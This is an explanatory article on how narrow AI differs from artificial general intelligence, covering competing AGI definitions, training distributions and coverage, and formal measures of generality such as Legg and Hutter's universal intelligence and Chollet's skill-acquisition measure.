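# Artificial general intelligence and narrow AI: handling new situations versus covering familiar ones

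## What do "narrow", "general" and "training distribution" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine that can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that its makers did not prepare it for. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. Narrow AI can handle only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. Stockfish, a free chess program, takes a chess position as input and returns a move. It beats every human player, but it cannot accept any other kind of problem. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and returns text. People can put almost any request into words, so it will attempt almost any task, such as answering a tax question, writing a sonnet, fixing a bug in a program or playing chess.

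Language models played chess poorly for a long time. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated them on the Elo scale of chess strength by having them play an engine whose skill levels each correspond to an estimated chess.com rating. The average chess.com user is rated about 611, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, is rated 2839. Only one model, OpenAI's o3 on its low setting, rated above the average user. Those models are now old, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large jump in chess between its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. Still, even a model that lost to casual players could do thousands of things that the chess engine Stockfish could not.

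### Performance and breadth

How well a system does a task is separate from how many tasks it can do. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes calculators as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general even though they could barely write a coherent paragraph.

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, turned the two dimensions into a grid. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. From the second level up, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English competes only with that of literate, fluent speakers. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance, which is to say its breadth. Some of their placements, from September 2023:

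| Level of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | Crowds of paid human workers online |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, image generators | None yet |
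| 4: Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman (better than every person) | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

The calculator is at level 0 only because the grid does not count it as AI; it does arithmetic better than any person. AlphaFold, at level 5, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The right-hand column is long out of date, but its reasoning is still useful. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so being strong in one subject does not raise its rating. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding, but rated them "emerging" overall because they were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy.

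Two categories, "narrow" and "general", are rather coarse. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, counts as narrow, and so does Stockfish, which plays only chess. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead grade generality in levels, based on the number and variety of tasks that a system masters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) traces their scheme to the complaint that "narrow or general" is a yes-or-no choice.

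Even a finer scale of breadth would not measure adaptation, which means coming to perform tasks for which a system's training held no close examples. Suppose that two systems perform the same thousand tasks equally well, but one had close examples of all thousand in its training, while the other had examples of a hundred and worked out the rest. Their breadth is identical, but only the second has shown adaptation. Morris and colleagues do account for this by requiring the ability to learn new skills in their general column. They reason that nobody can optimize a system in advance for every use. The people who made "AGI" a common term cared about that ability from the start.

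### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and an advanced form of such intelligence could set off an uncontrollable arms race. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, from managing a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do this work.

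Few people noticed the phrase, and it was later invented again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so"; *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. Goertzel said in an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that "Real AI" was too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. "Strong AI" had two problems: its natural opposite, "weak AI", poorly describes a program that plays champion-level chess, and the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase for a claim about machines having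 minds. Goertzel and Pennachin's book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), came out at the end of November 2006.

The term "artificial general intelligence" grew out of a complaint about narrow work. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, some researchers thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Pennachin and Goertzel write in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that general intelligence was the field's original aim, and that most researchers dropped it because it proved hard. They also doubt the usual defence of narrow work, that solutions to separate subproblems would one day add up to a mind. They argue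 that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) uses Deep Blue and Watson as examples of narrow AI. Watson, an IBM system, beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but moving it to insurance or call-center work would have required significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data. The paper compares this to performing brain surgery on an employee before every new kind of task. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) still describes narrow AI in much the same way, as systems that humans generally have to reprogram or reconfigure when the context changes a little.

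"Narrow" originally combined two ideas. A narrow system does few tasks, and it cannot take up another unless people rebuild it. Both were true of Deep Blue, and people had little reason to distinguish them. The 2007 book's description of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues quote, emphasizes the second idea. It says such systems should be able to learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when people built them.

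Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the label was "a pejorative" that sorted researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although many of the narrow projects later helped the field. Bryson has a point, since reinforcement learning, the method that made AlphaGo strong at the board game Go, is now a standard stage in building language models.

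### How a model learns, and what a test measures

Programmers wrote most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, whereas a modern model gets its abilities from examples. The model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the process of setting them.

A model that reads chest X-rays might be trained on examples from one hospital's patients over five years. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an image and y is the correct diagnosis. The training distribution, written P, describes how likely that source is to produce each kind of image, including kinds it produces rarely or never. The model computes an answer f(x) for each image, and a formula called the loss measures how far f(x) is from y. For each batch of examples, the computer works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in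 that direction. After enough rounds, the average loss on the training examples is low.

A low training loss proves little, because a model with enough weights can memorize its examples. Researchers therefore split the data in two, train on one part and test on the other, which Hardt (2025) calls the field's "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The test examples are fresh draws from P, so memorized answers help only if the same cases come up again. If the model is right on a fraction a of n fresh draws, the standard error of that figure is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 900 correct answers out of 1,000, this is just under one percentage point, so the model's true accuracy on P very probably lies between 88% and 92%. This estimate is reliable only if researchers avoid tuning their models to the test set. Hardt describes the common objection that researchers who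 compete for years on the same test end up fitting their models to its quirks, after which the scores overstate the models' accuracy.

Two models can give identical answers on every case that the training distribution P produces and different answers on all other cases. They will get the same score on every test drawn from P. But on cases from another source Q, such as a different hospital or the same hospital after it buys a new scanner, one model may always be right and the other always wrong.

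For example, suppose P consists of the one million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. One program adds digit by digit and carries, while another looks up the answer in a table of all one million sums. Both score 100% on any test from P, so we can't tell them apart by their scores. But given 1,204 + 3,377, which is outside P, the first program returns 4,581 and the second has no entry to return.

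Real changes of source are usually milder than this, but they still lower performance. Stanford AI Lab describes a collection of ten datasets whose test examples come from different cameras, hospitals or countries than the training examples, or from later years. The paper that presents the collection, *Wilds* (2020), selected changes that substantially lower performance, and it warns that no model can be expected to cope with arbitrary ones. Its datasets therefore include training examples from several settings, to give a model some chance of learning what stays constant between them. Mindful Modeler's *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* applies the same caution to headlines. Before claiming that a model reads X-rays better than a radiologist, people should check whether the test images match what radiologists see in a year, with the same share of healthy patients and the same difficulty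 and image quality.

An input that P would rarely or never produce is out of distribution. Models often do well on such inputs, but a test on P alone can't show that they will. The evidence has to come from trying the model on Q, or from some reason to think that P and Q are alike in the ways that matter.

### What goes into a language model

Language models learn by the same procedure, starting with an unusually broad P. In pretraining, the examples are passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, cut into short pieces called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when it gave the actual one a low probability. Musser notes that good prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. A model can correctly predict that 408 follows "17 × 24 =" either by multiplying or by recalling that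 line from its training data.

Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task. People, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs or a final answer is right) score each attempt, and training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This widens what the model has practiced, since developers can add kinds of tasks that are rare on the web. The model also learns from its own successful attempts, so from this stage on, "the training data" includes more than text that people wrote.

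Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The contents of the context window, the tokens that the model can take into account at once, change from one request to the next. In current models, the window often holds several hundred thousand tokens or more, enough for several books. A user can put the rules of an invented game into it and have the model play, which is called in-context learning. Unlike Watson, the model doesn't need to be reprogrammed for this.

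Models can also use more computation on a hard request. In test-time reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps enter the context window, so later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. An answer can therefore depend on a chain of steps that appears nowhere in the training data, even if each step is familiar.

### When training covers almost everything

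Deep Blue only played chess, so anyone could tell which tasks were familiar to it. This is harder to tell with a language model, because its training has included something close to most of what people ask for, and developers keep adding examples of whatever it does badly. Coverage is the extent to which a system's training contained close examples of the tasks it is later given, and a language model's coverage is very high.

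Broad training data helps users, but it makes it harder to tell whether a model is general in the older sense of coping with new situations. Mitchell objects to giving models the bar exam or the SAT, a US college entrance test, because a pass doesn't show whether the model repeated its training data or used a flexible ability. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions because solving a question reveals little about general intelligence if the model has already seen the solution. Private questions address contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, but they do less to address coverage. Even if a question about contract law is newly written, the model may have been trained on thousands of worked answers to similar questions.

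The same problem arises with a larger table of sums. If the table covered every pair of numbers below a million, most people who used it for household accounts would never find a missing entry. They could reasonably call it reliable, but they would have no grounds for saying that it can add. Similarly, if a model has seen examples of nearly everything, its successes don't show what it would do with something it has not seen.

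## How is AGI defined, and which definitions require coping with the new?

Under some definitions of AGI, a machine that handles only familiar tasks could qualify if it handles enough of them, while other definitions require it to handle new ones too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions along two axes. The first separates systems that can already do tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The second is the range of tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. "Important" usually means economically valuable.

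Two imaginary systems help compare the definitions. In training, System A learned 10,000 human jobs that together make up most of the world's paid work. It does each of them better than people do, but it cannot learn another. System B starts with few skills, but it can learn any human job in a week and keeps what it has learned.

### Definitions based on what a system can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must do better than humans, not just match them, but it can fall short at some kinds of work. How it acquired its skills does not matter, so System A qualifies, while System B does not qualify on its first day.

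Morris and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers behind the grid of performance and generality, like that economic value can be measured. But they point out that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear market price. Legal or social barriers may also prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of, so they would judge a system by what it can do rather than how it is used. They match OpenAI's threshold to their "exceptional" level, the fourth of five.

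A more modest definition goes back to Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. This doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Morris and colleagues are more specific. Their "competent" level requires a machine to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill. They consider this level closest to many earlier ideas of AGI.

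Goldfeder and colleagues treat the levels as a performance definition, which is only partly fair, because Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new tasks, and to know when to ask for help, a prerequisite for generality. System A fails that requirement, although it can do far more than most people. The requirement is in some tension with their rating rule, which is based only on performance on "most" tasks, so a system that was weak only at learning could satisfy it. System B also fails at first, because it lacks skills.

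*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, in which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality, doesn't set a threshold for AGI. Above a zero level for systems that can do nothing, it has five degrees:

1. An agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
2. It masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
3. It works across domains that draw on different abilities, for example language, logic and creativity.
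4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at level 1 and Waymo's self-driving car at level 2. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a browser and other tools. System A would reach level 4. System B has no obvious place at the start, because level 1 describes an agent that cannot transfer its skills to other tasks, and moving on to the next task is the one thing B does well.

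### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition: an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human intelligence. That theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The paper turns the theory's broad abilities into ten areas, each worth 10 points, and adapts tests designed for people. An AI that scored 100 would count as AGI.

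| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Two of the ten areas deal most directly with new things. On-the-spot reasoning covers problems that a person cannot solve from habit alone. It includes one point for "adaptation", which examiners can test with the Wisconsin card-sorting task, where the test-taker must work out an unstated sorting rule when told only whether each attempt was right. Long-term memory storage covers learning from recent experience, such as applying a new balance-sheet format that came up earlier in the week. GPT-5 earned 7 of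 the 20 points in these two areas, with none for adaptation, and 50 of the 80 points in the other eight. GPT-4 earned 0 of the 20 and 27 of the 80.

An unprepared system could therefore not reach 100, but System A might. It cannot learn a new occupation, but the memory tests require much less, such as recalling a grocery list or the plot of a film. Provided A can learn facts and short procedures, it could pass every test and still be unable to become a nurse if nursing was not among its 10,000 jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, similarly concludes that breadth in this definition means covering several domains, and that the definition does not require a system to cope with conditions outside its training distribution. The paper also credits the fixed list with preventing developers from choosing areas where their own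 models are strong.

Tests borrowed from psychology have a further problem. A vocabulary test is evidence of a person's ability to learn partly because people pick up words from broadly similar amounts of reading and conversation. A model may have been trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, so its score can't be interpreted the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions and using similar but distinct ones, in case a company has trained its model on the tests. Like keeping test questions private, this helps when a model has been trained on the questions themselves, but does little when its training has covered the material they test.

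The total can also mislead, because strong areas make up for missing ones. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 and still be badly impaired because it stored no new memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the way of averaging instead. Let x₁ to x₁₀ be the scores as fractions of full marks. The generalized mean with exponent p is

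((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. With p = 1/2 it drops to 49%, and as p approaches 0 it falls to 0 because one of GPT-5's ability scores is 0. Combining the results over a range of exponents gives about 24%. The 57% and 24% figures differ only in how far they let strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another.

These figures are now a year old and are a poor guide to current models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores in their original table. The general approach has spread, however. In a follow-up to the levels of AGI, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also propose a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

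### Definitions based on what a system can learn

In 2015 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that is not specialized for particular tasks but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". This is the same range as in Legg and Goertzel's description, but Shanahan's allows a system to start out unable to do any of the tasks.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests made of unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. This follows the researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), ARC Prize cautions that a top score on its latest test would not by itself prove AGI.

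The efficiency condition matters for System B because a computer can fit a great deal of practice into a week. Suppose B learns to handle customer complaints in that week by working through ten million simulated calls, while a human trainee needs a few hundred. ARC Prize's definition would exclude B because it needed far more experience than the trainee. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds a similar view about data. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, and would learn better.

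Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure speed. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They drop the word "general" because, in their view, people are specialists too. System B meets their definition only if it ends up better than people at each job and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do.

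Pei Wang, an AI researcher who has worked on general systems for decades, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains "insufficient" to mean that the system has finite storage and processing time, is open to demands without a fixed limit, and works in real time. It has to use past experience to predict what comes next and decide how to allocate its limited resources.

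If a very large training set gives a system a suitable answer to everything it meets, its knowledge is sufficient, and nothing it does calls for intelligence in Wang's sense. System A could work flawlessly for years without showing any. Wang defines intelligence and sets no threshold for AGI, but *Generative AI vs. AGI* derives a scale from his definition, on which a system is more generally intelligent if it can adapt to a wider class of environments with realistic resources.

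Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also equates intelligence with adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. This is a demanding standard because scientists work on questions that nobody has answered yet. System A doesn't meet it if it can only repeat the kinds of investigation covered in its training, but System B does if it can learn to do research.

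The verdicts on the two systems are as follows:

| Definition | What a system must be able to do | System A | System B on its first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Outperform people at most valuable work | Yes | No |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and learn new skills | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match an educated adult in ten areas | Possibly, if it passes the memory and card-sorting tests | No |
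| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, level 5 | Do every human cognitive task | No, level 4 | No |
| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as a person | No | Yes, if it needs no more practice than a person |
| Pei Wang | Adapt with limited knowledge and resources | No | Yes |
| Bennett | Adapt well enough to work as a scientist | No | Yes |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn to surpass people at any human task, and learn useful tasks beyond those | No | Only if it surpasses people and can go beyond human tasks |

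System B's failures are temporary. One copy would need about 192 years to learn 10,000 jobs at a week each, but a hundred copies that pooled what they learned would need less than two years. If B does the jobs better than people, it would then meet OpenAI's definition as well. B's rating would therefore change over time under the performance definitions but not under the learning definitions.

### The case for judging performance

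Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities rather than processes, so a machine need not think as people do or be conscious to qualify. Their reason is that people can observe what a system does, while its inner workings are harder to study and researchers disagree about what they would have to find there. Performance is also directly relevant to what governments and employers want to know. System A could replace people in most jobs even though it could not learn the 10,001st.

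Economic effects are an unreliable sign of generality. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. OpenAI's charter avoids this mistake by requiring performance across most kinds of work, but whether a system qualifies still depends on what work exists.

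Suppose that each year 3% of the jobs System A can do change so much that it can no longer do them. After 22 years it could do about 51% of the original list, and after 23 years slightly under half. If every job counts equally, A would stop being an AGI in the 23rd year, although nothing about it had changed. Its makers could retrain it, but then the learning would come from A and its engineers together. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) criticizes narrow AI in general on these grounds, arguing that the programmer's intelligence solves each new problem and the system has none of its own to apply.

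Defenders of performance definitions can reasonably answer that System A may be impossible. Lawyers have to apply statutes that did not exist when they trained, and programmers have to pick up new tools. Anyone who does such work well for years must be able to learn, so a test of real jobs over a long enough period also tests learning. How much learning it tests depends on the job. A system could apply a new tax rate, which is a small change to a familiar procedure, without being able to take up an unfamiliar occupation.

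### The case for judging learning

The main argument for definitions based on learning is that developers can improve performance by adding training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that people take results on batteries of benchmarks as evidence for or against general intelligence, but a score alone does not show how much the system practiced on similar questions. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's related point that older benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning, and that knowledge is comparatively easy for a model trained on vast amounts of text. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls the result of scaling up such models "broader narrow intelligence". The phrase fits System A well, whether or not it fits real models.

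Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that anyone who defines AGI by performance has to keep adding tests, because the number of possible skills has no limit. They say defining AGI by the ability to learn provides its own measure, which is how quickly a system masters something new.

Using that measure still requires someone to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Someone must also decide how well the system has to perform before it counts as having learned, which brings back a standard of performance. Morris and colleagues want tests to resemble real-world tasks that people value, and an artificial puzzle may be new to a system without telling us much about its ability to learn bookkeeping. More computers and more simulated practice can also speed up learning, which is why Chollet's version also takes account of experience and prior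 knowledge.

How long the learning lasts also matters. A language model loses what it learned from a manual in its context window once the user clears the window. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long contexts in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion", and argue that it uses a lot of computation and does not extend to work that builds on weeks of experience. System B keeps every job it has learned, so on a strict reading a long context would not be enough to match it. ARC Prize's definition is easier to satisfy in this respect, since a system can acquire skills efficiently without storing them permanently.

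A stronger objection is that several learning definitions class System B as an AGI on its first day, when it can do almost nothing. That seems odd if the term is meant to describe what a machine can do for people now, but less odd if it is meant as a warning about what the machine could do in a year. A hospital choosing software for tomorrow's shift should prefer System A, but a government planning for the next decade would have at least as much reason to pay attention to System B as to System A.

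A system that could do every human cognitive task would have to be able to learn, because learning an unfamiliar occupation is one of those tasks. Definitions based on the range of tasks a system can do therefore agree with definitions based on learning when that range is wide enough. They disagree when a definition requires only "most" tasks, because learning can then be among the tasks left out.

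## Can generality be measured, and is any system general without limit?

To measure how well a system copes with new tasks, researchers must choose the tasks and combine the results into a single score. One well-known formula covers every task that a computer could simulate. Another lets the examiner choose the tasks and lowers a system's score for the knowledge and practice it needed. Both depend on assumptions about which tasks matter, and this is mathematically unavoidable.

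### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to work them out as it acts.

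In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that guess is right only 18% of the time. A player who notices the bias and switches to guessing two heads is right 81% of the time.

Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all environments as follows:

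Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that a computer can simulate, including those that involve chance. The total reward in each can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
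- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a long random string has high complexity because the shortest program that prints it is usually little more than a copy of the string.

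Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098, so the simple one counts 128 times as much. An agent that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 0.00098. An agent that earns 1% of the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.00125, which is higher.

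Complex environments can still matter as a group because there can be so many of them. On Legg and Hutter's reference computer, no program may be the beginning of another. This leaves room for up to 896 ten-bit environments alongside the single three-bit one. Together, those 896 would have seven times the weight of the three-bit environment.

Chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer can run, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment consistent with what has happened so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks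 the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale, and thought that some learning programs might not be far behind people.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few hundred more bits of instructions, it could go through all strings of bits in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million. The whole program would be under 11,000 bits long but would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K would lead to the same contradiction with a higher threshold.

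Researchers can find a short program for an environment, but they can't in general prove that no shorter one exists. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore tried to estimate the measure. Any practical test has to use a finite sample of environments.

The weights are a more basic problem. With infinitely many environments, some have to count more than others, and Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Only 10 is correct on an intelligence test, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that preferring simplicity is part of intelligence.

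*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. What counts as simple also depends on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter point out that switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But a change of only seven bits would change a weight by a factor of 128.

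A high score would not strictly prove that an agent can adapt, either. Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1, so the best possible agent can expect to earn nearly all of its reward within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many sequences of events can occur in that many steps, so a large enough table, like the earlier table of sums, could list the best agent's action after each one and score almost as well, although nobody could build a table that big.

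### Charging for knowledge and practice

Developers can "buy" skill for a machine by building in knowledge or adding training data. To correct for this, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures intelligence by dividing what a system achieves by what it started with and what it was shown:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that the system has to reach, and ω is the value that the examiner places on reaching it.
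- C is a curriculum, meaning the sequence of situations and feedback that the system gets in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that often fails scores lower.
- GD is generalization difficulty. Take the system as it was before training, together with the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. GD is the fraction of the shortest adequate program for the test situations that someone would still have to write. It ranges from 0 to 1.
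- P stands for priors, the fraction of that adequate program that the system contained before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system received in training, as a multiple of the same program's length.

The program lengths are the same kind of quantity as K, so nobody can compute this measure exactly either.

Suppose the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. For both, GD is 0.5, and θ and ω are 1. The first system learns the task from ten examples, which supply the missing 800 bits, so its experience is 0.8. The task adds 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 to its total before averaging.

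The second system needs a million examples to reach the same skill. It learns so little from each one that later examples still contain information it should already have learned. If the examples provide an average of 0.8 bits each, its experience is 800,000 / 1,000 = 800, and the task adds only 0.5 / 800.2, or about 0.0006.

The quick learner therefore scores about 800 times higher, rather than the 100,000 times higher that simply counting examples would give. Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. The quick learner's score would stay the same even if it were shown all million examples, because once it had learned the task, the remaining examples would add no such information.

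Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers a system's score in this formula, so a language model that has to learn a card game loses little for knowing Roman history. But if its training contained close examples of the game, its priors are high and its generalization difficulty may be close to zero. The imaginary System A, which does 10,000 jobs but cannot learn another, would score about zero on each of those jobs.

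A machine that can do most of the world's work could still score zero on Chollet's measure. That seems odd, but it is reasonable for a measure meant to guide research on systems that adapt. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by the word comes down to acquiring skills efficiently.

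Chollet also doubts that the simplest program that fits past cases is the best preparation for new ones. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short rule, "true if the number is above zero", fits both. So does a longer program that stores the points and gives each new point the label of its nearest neighbour. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", the short rule gets it wrong and the longer program gets it right. If the label is "false", the reverse happens, so the learner can't tell from the first two points which program to trust.

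### No free lunch

The same difficulty affects every learner. Suppose eight kinds of mushroom differ in three yes-or-no features: a red cap, white gills and a ring on the stem. A learner knows that the four kinds without a red cap are edible and that two of the kinds with a red cap are poisonous. The learner has to guess whether the other two red-capped kinds are poisonous.

There are four possibilities for these two kinds, all consistent with everything the learner has seen. The table shows how many of the learner's two guesses are correct in each case.

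| The truth about the two unseen kinds | Learner guesses both poisonous | Learner guesses both edible | Learner guesses only the first is poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poisonous | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second poisonous | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both edible | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

If the four possibilities are equally likely, every learner averages one correct guess out of two, the same as tossing a coin. Each unseen kind is poisonous in exactly two of the four cases, so either guess about it is right half the time. Learning whether the seventh kind is poisonous would not help a learner guess about the eighth. This is a small example of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for search and optimization methods.

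The result depends on the four possibilities being equally likely. If red caps are instead usually a reliable warning, there might be a 70% chance that both kinds are poisonous and a 10% chance of each of the other cases. Then the learner that guesses "both poisonous" averages 1.6 correct guesses out of 2, or 80%, while the one that guesses "both edible" averages 20%. The first learner does better only because its assumption about red caps is usually right. To cope with new situations, a machine needs assumptions of this kind, either built in or learned from earlier experience.

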